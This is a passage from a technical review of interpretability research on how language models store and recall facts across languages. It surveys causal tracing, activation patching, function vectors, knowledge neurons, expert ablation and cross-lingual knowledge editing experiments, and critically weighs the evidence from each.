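1. Enrichment: the early feed-forward parts add attributes of the subject to the state of its last token. For "Iron Man", the logit lens shows "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" there.
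2. Relation: information about what the prompt asks for reaches the last token.
3. Extraction: the last token uses the relation to pick out one attribute from the subject's state, mostly through attention heads.

Extracting the answer takes more than copying the top-ranked word from the subject's state. The correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that state, but it ranked first in what attention passed to the last token. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top word in the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention extracted the answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the questions, and the feed-forward parts did so for 31.3%.

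The steps occur in the same order in newer models. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the last token's state from one English prompt to another in four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. If the source prompt asks for the language of France and the target prompt asks for its capital, the output "French" shows that the relation has transferred. If the source prompt instead asks for the capital of Japan, the output "Tokyo" shows that the state now determines the specific answer. In Llama 3 8B, with a success threshold of 40%, the relation began to transfer at layer 10 and the specific answer at layer 20. Raising the threshold to 50% moves the relation's starting point to layer 14, but the relation still comes first in all four models.

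Findings are less consistent about which parts of a layer retrieve facts. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Qwen models rely more on attention than on feed-forward parts to store facts, unlike GPT models. For facts that depend on a date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that feed-forward parts at the last token help select the object that fits the year.

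### The same steps in eleven languages

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, repeated these tests in English and ten other languages. Two of their three models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), are decoder-only, meaning they have a single stack of layers, like Llama 2. The third, mT5 (3.7 billion), has two stacks. Its encoder reads the whole prompt, and its decoder then writes the answer, using cross-attention to read the encoder's final states.

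The researchers used only facts that a model completed correctly, so their results can't show which step goes wrong when a model fails to recall a fact. However, *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that a model's answers rarely agree across languages when it fails to align the subject's names in those languages.

This restriction also left very few facts in some languages. XGLM completed 1,812 facts correctly in English and 1,380 in Spanish, but only 116 in Korean and 6 in Japanese. EuroLLM completed 2,332 in English and 42 in Japanese. Fierro and colleagues excluded the languages in which the models did worst from their main analysis.

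Causal tracing gave similar patterns across languages, but the patterns differed between models. EuroLLM and mT5 had an early site at the subject's last token, as GPT-2 XL does. XGLM didn't, even in English. In the late layers, both the feed-forward parts and attention mattered in all three models, whereas attention dominates in GPT-2 XL.

Attention knockout showed that information about the subject reaches the last token mainly in the later layers, as in English models. Blocking attention to the other words hurt XGLM most in the early layers but still had an effect through the final ones, while in EuroLLM and mT5 the damage peaked twice, early and late. These results are harder to interpret because the other words both express the relation and show which language the question is in, and knockout can't separate the effects of the two.

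The extraction counts also differed from those for GPT-2 XL. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the feed-forward parts produced the answer for most languages, often when attention had not already done so in an earlier layer, though attention still dominated in English. In mT5, cross-attention accounted for most extractions.

This contrast between English and the other languages may come partly from how the researchers counted extractions. An extraction counts only if the top word is the first token of the final answer, in the language of the question. Suppose attention brings "Berlin" to the last token of a Russian question in a form closest to the English word, and a later feed-forward part converts it to Russian. The count would credit the feed-forward part with the whole extraction, although attention had retrieved the city. The late feed-forward parts clearly matter for answers in other languages,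 but this test doesn't show whether they retrieve the object or express it in the language of the question.

### Copying an English question into a Spanish one

Fierro and colleagues copied the last token's state from an English prompt into another prompt, one layer at a time, to separate relation, language and object. They used three kinds of prompt pair. The table shows what the patched model should answer, depending on what the copied state already contains.

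| Source prompt | Target prompt | Nothing yet | Relation | Relation and language | Object too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | German | Berlin | Berlin | Paris |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es (Germany's capital is) | Berlín | Berlín | Berlin | Paris |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es (France's official language is) | francés | París | Paris | Paris |

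In the first kind of pair, both prompts are in English and differ only in relation and subject. Patching the middle layers made the models answer "Berlin", because the patched state carried the relation "capital" but the model still took the subject from the target prompt. Patching later layers made them answer "Paris", because the state then contained the object. The answer changed from "Berlin" to "Paris" at the layers where the extraction count for English also peaked.

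In the second kind of pair, both prompts ask for a capital, but in different languages. The answer "Berlin", without the Spanish accent, shows that the copied state carries English as the output language but not yet Paris. If the state carried the object before the language, the model should answer "París", in Spanish, at some layers.

The results supported the first order. For English–Spanish pairs, EuroLLM gave language-first answers, like "Berlin", in 34% of cases and answers like "París" in 5%. The figures were 64% and 5% for Russian, and 76% and 0.1% for Korean. Language-first answers were also more common for every language in XGLM and mT5, though sometimes only slightly. In XGLM's Japanese pairs, they appeared only 3% of the time, and the other kind never appeared.

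These percentages count only pairs in which the two languages spell the answer differently. They also leave many pairs unexplained. In two thirds of EuroLLM's Spanish pairs, no patch gave an answer like "Berlin". The language and the object may have arrived at nearly the same layer, or the patch may have produced something else.

The third kind of pair shows whether the relation arrives before the language. Both prompts are about France, so "París" means the copied state brought the relation but not English. If English arrived first, the model should answer "French". On its own, "París" could also mean that the state already contains the city and takes only the language from the target prompt. This is unlikely, because in the second kind of pair the models rarely gave the source prompt's object in the target language. The table shows the percentage of pairs that produced each kind of answer.

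| Language of target prompt | XGLM, like "París" | XGLM, like "French" | EuroLLM, like "París" | EuroLLM, like "French" | mT5, like "París" | mT5, like "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 18 | 4 | 42 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Vietnamese | 9 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Turkish | 36 | 6 | 57 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Russian | 65 | 4 | 62 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Ukrainian | 17 | 17 | 66 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Korean | 41 | 22 | 71 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
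| Arabic | 40 | 2 | 53 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

In the two decoder-only models, the relation usually arrives first, then the language, and then the object. The exceptions are Vietnamese in EuroLLM and Ukrainian in XGLM. In each case, the model's training is not meant to cover the language. But each exception is based on only 12 answers, so it may be due to chance.

Both kinds of answer are rare in mT5. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the relation and the language reach its last token at around the same time, in layers 15 to 19. They suggest that mT5 doesn't need to collect them in stages, because its decoder can read the encoder's finished states from the start. In a decoder-only model, the states of the earlier words are still changing from layer to layer, so it may help to read each kind of information when it is clearest. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. In every language,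 the few informative answers from mT5 also tend to suggest the opposite order, with the output language arriving slightly before the relation.

The number of pairs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. XGLM has 962 English–Hebrew examples of the second kind of pair, but it completed only 13 Hebrew facts correctly, so each of those facts must appear about 74 times on average. The Spanish, Russian and Arabic results for EuroLLM are much more reliable, since each draws on more than 1,600 facts.

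### An instruction that works on any subject

In the middle layers, the last token seems to hold something like an instruction, such as "give the capital, in English", which later layers apply to whatever subject the prompt contains. Fierro and colleagues call this a function vector, a term from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023).

Todd and colleagues gave models lists of solved examples, such as countries with their capitals or words with their opposites. They looked for the attention heads that did most to convey the task, and added up the average outputs of those heads:

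v = sum of the average outputs of the selected heads

In GPT-J, ten attention heads were enough. Adding v to the last token's state made the model perform the task on a new word without any examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2.

The vector can't contain the answer, because the same vector works for different countries. It also lost most of its effect when the researchers added it in the late layers, which suggests that the layers after it still have to carry out the task.

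Fierro and colleagues use the term more loosely, since they copied the last token's whole state and didn't pick out particular heads. The state still behaved the same way, in that the instruction from an English question worked on a subject named in Russian, Korean or Arabic. Shared spelling can't explain this, because these languages don't use the Latin alphabet.

This result is hard to explain under the separate-space hypothesis. If the Korean name for Germany led only to facts stored in a Korean form, an instruction formed in English should not be able to extract "Berlin" from it. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of the subject and the relation are largely independent of language.

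They also found that when both prompts asked for the same relation, patching in the English version at the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM barely changed the probability of the target prompt's own answer (such as "Berlín") in most languages, and raised it in some. In mT5, the patches always lowered it. An English-like space could explain why English works so well in the decoder-only models, but so could a neutral space if the models understand English questions better.

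### When does the model use the language?

Fierro and colleagues describe extraction as language-specific because information about the language reaches the last token before information about the object does. This seems to conflict with the Toronto example, in which Llama 2 turned the object into a Chinese word only in its last layers.

The two findings can both be true. A state can encode that the answer should be in Chinese for several layers before the model uses that information. During those layers, attention could add Ottawa to the state in a form that is shared across all languages and closest to the English word. The logit lens would then show "Ottawa", even though the state already specifies Chinese.

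Patching can't show when the model uses the instruction, because researchers see only the final answer. If a patch changes "Berlín" to "Berlin", the model may have extracted the city's English name, or it may have extracted a language-neutral representation of the city and chosen the English spelling later. The order in which information arrives therefore doesn't show whether extraction depends on the language.

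### Is the order different in translation?

Both when a model translates a word and when it recalls a fact, the language reaches the last token before the content of the answer does. In translation, Llama 2 switched to Italian before it switched to "book", and in factual recall, EuroLLM switched to English before it switched to "Paris". Dumas and colleagues, who ran the Llama 2 experiment, describe the two orders as opposite, but the difference is smaller than that suggests. In factual recall, the relation comes before the language, and the translation experiment didn't look for an equivalent.

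The experiment couldn't have detected a separate step in which Llama 2 identifies the task before the target language, because both prompts asked for a translation. Even if there were such a step, copying the task information from one prompt to the other would have changed nothing.

Some evidence suggests that these are separate pieces of information. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built function vectors from translations out of English into one language, such as Spanish. In three small models, these vectors also made correct translations into other languages more likely. Given the English word "password", one model became more likely to produce the word's translations in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Czech. In Gemma 2 2B, eight of the ten most important heads were the same for every output language tested.

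*Translation Heads* (2026) also found that the heads that carry the output language are mostly different from those that carry the meaning of the sentence. Of the heads in either group, only 13% were in both. So a factual question and a translation prompt might follow the same order after all, with the task first, then the language and then the content.

Other differences could still affect the timing. The translation prompts name the output language just before the last token, and five solved examples repeat the pattern. In a factual question, the model has to infer the output language from the wording. Dumas and colleagues also studied the English-centric Llama 2 in detail, while Fierro and colleagues chose models with more balanced training. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) suggests that differences between models can matter. In Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, patches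 changed a translation's language and part of speech at the same layer, and the two were more closely tied than in Llama 3. The clearest comparison would run both tasks on the same model.

### English was the only source language

Fierro and colleagues always copied the state from an English question in their patching experiments. They therefore measured at which layer a copied state can switch the output to English, but didn't test whether a state from a Russian question can switch an English question's output to Russian at the same layer.

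English may be a special case. In Qian and Scherrer's translation tests, switches to English began to work just before the content appeared, while most switches to other languages began to work only well after it. If factual recall works the same way, a model could select the language before retrieving the object when it answers in English, but after retrieving it when it answers in Russian. In that case, the second order (relation, object, language) would fit the Toronto example even better, since the model would select Chinese after retrieving Ottawa.

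Their prompts were different, however, because they ended with the name of the output language and a colon, so at the last token the model could get the language from the word beside it. Fierro and colleagues' results also hint that the model doesn't choose the language late. If the state had carried the object but only a weak preference for English, the model should often have produced "París" in the second kind of pair, but it seldom did. This evidence again comes only from English source prompts, so it can't show how strongly a Russian question would have set the language by that layer.

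### Capital cities in larger models

Schut and colleagues asked for capital cities in several languages, using the same four models in which they had looked for English words. These models have between 27 billion and 141 billion parameters, much larger than the models Fierro and colleagues used.

Their first test mixed the states from two questions about the same fact. If each state is the sum of a part for the city and a part for the language, then

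α × h(question in Dutch) + (1 − α) × h(question in English) = Ottawa part + α × Dutch part + (1 − α) × English part

α is a number between 0 and 1. The Ottawa part stays at full strength for any α, so the model should always get the city right and only the language of the answer should change. This roughly held for most models, whose accuracy on the mixtures generally lay between their accuracies in the two languages.

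Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that languages share the representation of a fact, but two separate representations could give similar results. With α at 0.2, a Dutch version of the fact would have a fifth of its normal strength and an English version four fifths, so the model could use the English version. At 0.8, it could use the Dutch one. Accuracy would stay high at both ends of the range because the researchers accepted the right city in either language. Mixtures near 0.5 are more informative, because neither version would have more than about half of its strength. A stricter test would require the answer in a third language, as was the case for most of the averages in the translation experiments.

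Across the mixtures, all four models were most likely to answer in English. Gemma's next most common answer language was German, followed by French and then Dutch. Schut and colleagues interpret this as further support for an English-centric space. The result fits a language-neutral space with a default towards English at the output equally well, because the test shows the language of the answer, not the form in which the model retrieved the city.

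In their second test, causal tracing, two sites stood out in every model, one at the subject in the middle layers and another in later layers. Their positions were similar across languages. This agrees with what Fierro and colleagues found within each of their models. The comparison isn't exact, because languages split the same name into different numbers of tokens, and some needed more noise than others before the model lost the answer.

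Similar sites also don't show that the languages use the same stored fact. A layer has thousands of neurons, and the English and Dutch versions of a fact could depend on different neurons in the same layer. Causal tracing would still identify that layer for both.

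## Is a fact stored once or once per language?

Causal tracing finds similar sites in different languages, so it is tempting to conclude that a model keeps one copy of each fact. But "stored once" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- The same layers matter in both languages. Causal tracing is enough to establish this.
- The same neurons or weights matter. Researchers have to find the important neurons in each language separately, then check that switching off the shared ones damages the fact in both languages and leaves other facts intact.
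- A change carries over. Researchers have to change the fact using only one language and then ask about it in another.

Two languages could use different neurons in the same layer, so the first claim doesn't imply the second. If each language used 20 of a layer's 10,000 neurons to recall a fact, two random sets would share only 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 neurons on average. Even two or three shared neurons would be far more than expected by chance, but causal tracing can't detect such an overlap.

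The second claim doesn't imply the third, because a neuron has two sets of weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, call them the key weight k and the value weight v. The value weight is the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state x, and the key weight determines how strongly it does so. In simplified form,

activation = σ(x · k)

where σ is a function that suppresses low inputs. The imaginary neuron that supplied "Ottawa" only when its input exceeded 1 fits this description. That model stores the fact once, in v, but only English questions activate the neuron. If someone changed v to "Toronto", the English answer would change and the Japanese one would not.

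### Knowledge neurons

A knowledge neuron is one that contributes strongly to a particular factual answer. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for knowledge neurons that English and Chinese share. They tested multilingual BERT and mGPT, a GPT-style model that covers 61 languages. For each question, they scored every neuron:

score = (w − w′) × ∫ ∂P/∂w dα, with α running from 0 to 1

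Here w is the neuron's normal activation, w′ is a baseline the researchers obtained by masking a word of the question, and P is the probability of the correct answer. The integral averages how much P changes per unit of activation as the activation moves from w′ to w. If the activation rises from 1 to 5 and each unit adds 0.02 to P, the score is 0.08. They repeated this for every word, added up the scores and rescaled them. They kept the neurons that scored above a cutoff in both languages, and found most of these in the last one or two layers.

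They then suppressed or amplified the neurons and compared two changes:

success = change in P for the fact / change in P for an unrelated fact

They added the ratio for suppression to the ratio for amplification. Neurons with no special connection to the fact should therefore score about 2.

| Neurons changed | English, mBERT | English, mGPT | Chinese, mBERT | Chinese, mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
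| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Found in one language, tested in the other | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Each language's neurons in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons store facts in a form that doesn't depend on language. The Chinese results support this, but the English ones hardly do, since the shared neurons score only slightly above 2 and changing each language's neurons in turn works better. The middle row suggests that most knowledge neurons are specific to one language, because those found in one language affect the fact in the other only a little more than they affect an unrelated fact. The shared neurons are also in late layers, which turn a retrieved object into a word, so they may help to express the answer without storing the fact.

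One wording per fact is also a weak basis for finding neurons, because a model can answer differently when someone rephrases the question. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore used 7,849 facts in seven languages with more than 170,000 questions, about three wordings per fact in each language. Their score accounts for how much a neuron's contribution varies between wordings and languages. Many of the neurons they selected were again in the last few layers. Suppressing or amplifying these neurons affected the model's recall of the fact in various languages, and a single edit to them could change the fact in all of the languages.

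This is better evidence that languages share some neurons for a fact. It doesn't show that an edit made in English would carry over to other languages, because Cao and colleagues chose which neurons to edit using questions in every language.

### Neurons that every language needs

*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of 20 open models has a small set of neurons it needs in all six languages tested (English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili). A neuron here is any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention. The researchers ran 1,000 web sentences per language through each model and looked for neurons whose removal consistently changed the output of their layer by more than a set amount.

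A neuron counted as shared if it passed this test in all six languages. Any other neuron that passed it counted as exclusive to a language, even if it passed in five. Each language's exclusive neurons made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons, and so did the shared ones.

Switching off either the shared or the exclusive neurons severely damaged the models. Switching off the same number of random neurons hardly affected their perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives the correct next token. In older models such as the first LLaMA and Qwen1.5, the shared and exclusive neurons were about equally important. In Qwen2.5, losing the shared neurons raised perplexity in every language, often by several orders of magnitude more than losing the exclusive ones. A rise from 10 to 10,000 would mean that the typical probability of the correct token had fallen from 10%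 to 0.01%.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues interpret the shared neurons as a language-neutral core that supports abstract thought, but models probably don't store individual facts there. The researchers selected neurons that mattered across all kinds of sentences, which would exclude a neuron that mattered only for Canada's capital. Their training experiment also suggests that the core doesn't hold individual facts. When they trained only the exclusive neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on more general text, its average score rose by 4.0 points on translated math problems but by only 1.7 on exam questions that require more knowledge. They concluded that the training mainly improved the model's thinking, not its factual recall.

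### The experts behind one answer

Bandarkar and colleagues used inconsistent answers across languages to look for the parts of a model needed to recall a single fact. If a mixture-of-experts model answers a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, the experts it uses only when it answers correctly may be involved in recalling the fact.

Both of their models have 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and use eight of them for each token. The method has these steps:

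1. Ask the question in every language and record the average weight of each expert over all the tokens of the question and the answer.
2. Subtract the expert's average weight in that language, so that an expert for Korean grammar doesn't look like an expert for the fact.
3. Leave out the first and last few layers, and about 5% of the experts because they are highly active for many questions.
4. Use a rank test to find experts with higher weights in the languages where the answer was correct, and require a minimum difference between the two groups.
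5. Keep at most 25 experts, switch them off together and ask the question again in every language.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 381 | 325 |
| Experts switched off, average | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost with another question's experts off | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Lost with random experts off | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions left with no correct answer in any language | 69 | 38 |

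About 0.3% of the experts thus account for a third to a half of the correct answers. The effect is specific to the question, because switching off the experts for a different question did little more damage than switching off random ones.

Switching off one set of experts in GLM-4.5-Air removed the correct answer in every language for 18% of the questions. This suggests that several languages may depend on the same components, although the model may have answered some of these questions correctly in only one or two languages to begin with. However, more than half of GLM's correct answers remained correct. The models also gained some correct answers when experts were off, so Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that the models can recall the same fact in more than one way.

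An expert is much larger than a neuron, so two languages could use the same expert but different neurons inside it. The averages in the first step also include the tokens of the answer, so an expert could stand out because the model uses it to write "Homo habilis", not because the model uses it to recall which species made the first stone tools. Switching the expert off would spoil the answer in either case. The researchers say they can't tell whether these experts store a fact or contribute to the answer in some other way. Encouraging the models to use the experts in all languages did not help, so the experts may be necessary for an answer but not sufficient.

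The method can't work on a fact that a model gets right in every language, because there is no failure to compare with. Switching off experts was also noticeably less effective when a model had answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages. The results therefore apply to fragile knowledge, and models may store the best-known facts differently.

Rewording a question within English can cause similar fragility. Given 11 English wordings of each question instead of translations, GLM-4.5-Air answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly for 76 of 250 questions. Switching off the experts identified from these rewordings removed 34.5% of its correct answers, compared with 50.1% for experts identified from translations of the same question set.

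### Changing a fact in English

Knowledge editing tests the third claim directly. Researchers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to an English question, then ask the same question in other languages. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) defines an edit as successful only if the new answer's translation becomes the model's most probable answer in the other language and answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

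Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used a weaker criterion. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if the model would still not have given it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing, and AlphaEdit, a later method designed to better protect existing knowledge. All the edits were in English. The table shows the percentage of successful edits on two sets of facts.

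| Method and facts | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 97 | 90 | 59 | 54 | 58 |
| ROME, CounterFact | 51 | 73 | 50 | 47 | 34 |
| ROME, zsRE | 76 | 83 | 63 | 61 | 51 |

AlphaEdit's results on CounterFact are the easiest to interpret, because nearly all of its edits worked in English. Most edits carried over to German, but far fewer carried over to the other languages. ROME did better in German than in English, the language of the edit, which means many of its edits must have failed in English itself.

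The figures for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese may still overstate transfer. Unedited models probably prefer the old answer most of the time, since a third method, MEMIT, succeeded in only 5% of the English cases on CounterFact, 7% of the Hindi and 9% of the Urdu. An edit that only made this preference more random would raise the success rate towards 50%, which is close to AlphaEdit's rate in these three languages. The German result is clearly higher, although some of the new answers may be names that German and English spell the same way.

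### Why an edit may not carry over

ROME treats one weight matrix W in a feed-forward part as a memory. The subject of the question produces a vector of neuron activations, the key, and W turns this key into a value that encodes the object. To change a fact, ROME works out which value v₁ would produce the new answer for the English key k₁. It then adds the difference:

r₁ = v₁ − W k₁

ΔW = r₁ × (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)

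The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. For the English key, the edit adds exactly r₁. A Hindi question produces a different key, k₂, so it gets

ΔW k₂ = α r₁, with α = (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)

The edit therefore points in the same direction for a Hindi question but has a different strength. An edit made directly in Hindi would add its own vector r₂. Verma and colleagues split r₂ into γ r₁, which lies along the English edit, and a remainder at right angles to it. The gap between what Hindi needs and what it gets is then

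|r₂ − α r₁|² / |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |remainder|² / |r₁|²

These are the average values for ROME at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Language | Strength received (α) | Strength needed along r₁ (γ) | Size of remainder relative to r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

So an English edit reaches Hindi at about 3% of its strength. Even at full strength, it would lack the remainder, which accounts for about 95% of the squared gap. Choosing the best layer for each fact reduced the remainder only to between 0.77 and 0.80.

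These values don't show that each language has a separate copy of the fact. From the last two columns, the cosine between the English edit and the native one is roughly 0.46 for German and between 0.2 and 0.3 for the other languages. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the edits overlap considerably, though some of the overlap may be common to all edits and not specific to the fact. The remaining difference could arise even if the fact were shared, because a Hindi edit has to make a Hindi word more probable and so would need a direction of its own.

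The gap is also a poor predictor of whether a particular edit carries over. It had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.18 with the advantage of native editing over transfer, so it accounts for 1% to 3% of the variation. Narrowing the gap didn't reliably help either. When Verma and colleagues trained the model to represent the same subject more similarly across languages, α for Hindi rose from 0.03 to 0.62, but the success rate barely changed, from 49.6% to 50.2%. The success rate rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu and fell from 73% to 61% in German.

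They don't claim to have ruled out shared representations, and they note that the layer an editing method changes may not be the layer where the model retrieves the fact. If an edit made in one language carried over to another, that would be good evidence for shared storage, but a failure to carry over may reflect a flaw in the editing method.

### Edits in Chinese and English

Most editing tests use facts translated from English. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) instead started from Chinese and wrote 1,010 pairs of true and false answers on subjects such as Chinese literature and history. They edited about 1,000 facts at once and measured the percentage of the new answer's tokens that the model predicted correctly. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B.

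| Method | Language of the edit | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| MEMIT | English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| MEMIT | Both | 63.2 | 72.7 |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.8 | 19.5 |
| PMET | English | 43.2 | 19.6 |

MEMIT's edits seem to transfer very little between English and Chinese. After English edits, the model gets 44.4% of the tokens right in Chinese, but a model can get some tokens right without learning the new fact, for example if the first half of a name makes the second half predictable. Results for PMET, another editing method, give a rough idea of how the unedited model would have scored, because they hardly depend on the language of the edit, as if PMET had changed almost nothing. Compared with those results, MEMIT's transfer was close to zero in both directions.

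Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes for Chinese and English and found a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.04. They conclude that models store multilingual knowledge in separate subspaces. However, the neurons that changed most overlapped considerably. The Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) reached almost 0.32 with 1,000 edits, so nearly half of the neurons in each set were also in the other. If each set contains the top 5% of neurons, as in one of their related tests, chance would give an index of about 0.03. Edits in the two languages thus changed many of the same neurons in different ways. These may be neurons that any large batch of edits changes, so the overlap doesn't show that the two versions of a particular fact share neurons.

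The researchers also found that editing in both languages at once produced almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes. This adds little evidence for separate storage, because MEMIT's formula adds up the changes for all facts in a batch, with only a modest correction for overlap.

### How a model could come to share a fact

A model could learn a fact separately in each language, learn it once from text in several languages, or learn it in one language and then use it in others. Consistent answers across languages don't show which of these happened. Ifergan and colleagues, as cited by Verma and colleagues, found that models can answer consistently without sharing representations between languages. The same study found that edits carry over better between languages with the same script.

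The ECLeKTic questions are better evidence for the third history. If a model learned only from German text who dubs Brad Pitt, and it can name the voice actor in Indonesian, then the model is using one copy of the fact for both languages.

How a fact is stored also seems to depend on how common it is. Bandarkar and colleagues cite several studies that found language-independent storage, but also one by Liu and colleagues (2025) that found widespread exceptions, especially among less common facts.

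A small training experiment suggests that little carries over from one language to another without an added prompt. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, trained Llama 3.1 70B further on 100,000 statements about Korean culture and tested it on 1,345 multiple-choice questions about Korea. Training on the statements in Korean left its accuracy almost unchanged in both Korean and English. Training on English translations raised its accuracy in English by 1.8 percentage points and lowered it in Korean by 1.3. Training on the Korean statements with "Let's think in Korean" before each one raised its accuracy in English by 1.7 points.

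These gains amount to about 25 questions, so chance may explain part of them. The statements also weren't written to cover the test questions. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a model can recall in English a fact it learned in Korean. Asking about the facts in the statements themselves would be more informative.

### Facts that models know better outside English

Kang and Kim mainly wanted to find out whether models know some facts better in a language other than English. They gave models exam questions about China, Korea and the Arab world, both in the original language and in machine-translated English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the original language first.

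| Model | Chinese / English | Korean / English | Arabic / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5 / 54.5 | 63.6 / 60.3 | 61.6 / 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.5 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7 / 52.8 | 69.6 / 62.1 | 79.9 / 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7 / 61.2 | 78.1 / 67.6 | 83.8 / 77.5 |

Models did better in the original language in 10 of the 12 comparisons, with Mistral and Llama in Arabic as the exceptions. This result counts against the English-space hypothesis, under which models should seldom succeed in another language where they fail in English. But machine translation may have made some questions harder, especially where it garbled a name or a cultural term. In that case, the model could have the fact in a shared form but fail to identify the subject of the English question.

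The averages also obscure how few questions show a stable difference between languages. Kang and Kim looked for questions that Llama 3.1 answered correctly in English and wrongly in another language, or the reverse, in all three runs. It got 36 questions right only in Chinese and 24 only in English, together 6% of the set. For Korean, the counts were 51 and 27, also 6%. For Arabic, they were 42 and 95, or 9%. The model thus fails to recall some facts in each language that it recalls in the other.

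Models can recall some of the missing facts when told to think in another language. When the models were asked in English but told to think in Korean and answer in English, Gemini's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 69.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 62.1% to 63.2%. The gains are small, and the instruction changes the text a model writes as well as its hidden states, so they don't show where the model had stored the facts.

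### Which facts and which languages?

For widely documented facts, such as major capitals, it is unclear whether a model stores one shared copy or several. Several copies would explain the lower damage for facts known in more than 80% of languages, but so would many routes to one copy.

If a model learned an obscure fact from one language and can also recall it in a second, that is clearer evidence that the fact is stored once. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have a single copy that it can't access from the second language.

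The best evidence that edits carry over between languages comes from English and German, while the most evidence that they don't comes from English and Chinese. German is closer to English than Chinese is in script, vocabulary and spelling of names, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. Hindi and Urdu could help separate these factors, because they are closely related but use different scripts. If edits made in Hindi carried over to Urdu much better than edits made in English did, a shared script could not be the reason.

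## Why does a model know a fact in English and miss it in another language?

A model may miss a fact in Korean because it learned the fact only from English text and can't retrieve it when asked in Korean. That is unlikely to explain why a model misses the capital of Canada in Chinese, since Chinese text must mention it often enough. Something can also go wrong while the model processes the question, and two studies from 2025 differ on where. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to conversion, the late step that turns the retrieved object into a word in the language of the question. Lu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Paths Not Taken*, place most errors earlier, because the English answer never became readable in the middle layers.

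### Right in the middle layers, wrong at the end

Wang and colleagues built KLAR from facts in Qi and colleagues' test set. They had GPT-3.5 write five wordings for each relation and translate them. The 20 relations include religions, instruments and manufacturers, but capitals, continents and official languages account for 52% of the facts. They tested Llama 2 7B in 12 of KLAR's 17 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. Llama 2 answered 81% of the questions correctly in English, 78% in Spanish and 54% in Chinese. BLOOM answered 47%, 44% and 36% correctly in the same three languages.

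At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank the whole vocabulary and recorded the ranks of the correct answer in English and in the language of the question. When Llama 2 answered correctly, both words began to climb around layer 12. At layer 28, the English word began to fall while the other kept climbing. BLOOM, which has 24 layers, showed the same pattern at layers 15 and 19.

They also compared the last token's hidden states for pairs of questions in two languages. For questions about different relations, such as the capital of Canada and the official language of Spain, the similarity dropped around layer 9. For questions about the capitals of two countries, it dropped from layer 12 in Llama 2. For questions about the same fact, it peaked at about 0.8 and stayed high until layer 28. Llama 2 therefore seems to work out the relation first, then the object, and finally adapt the result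 to the language of the question.

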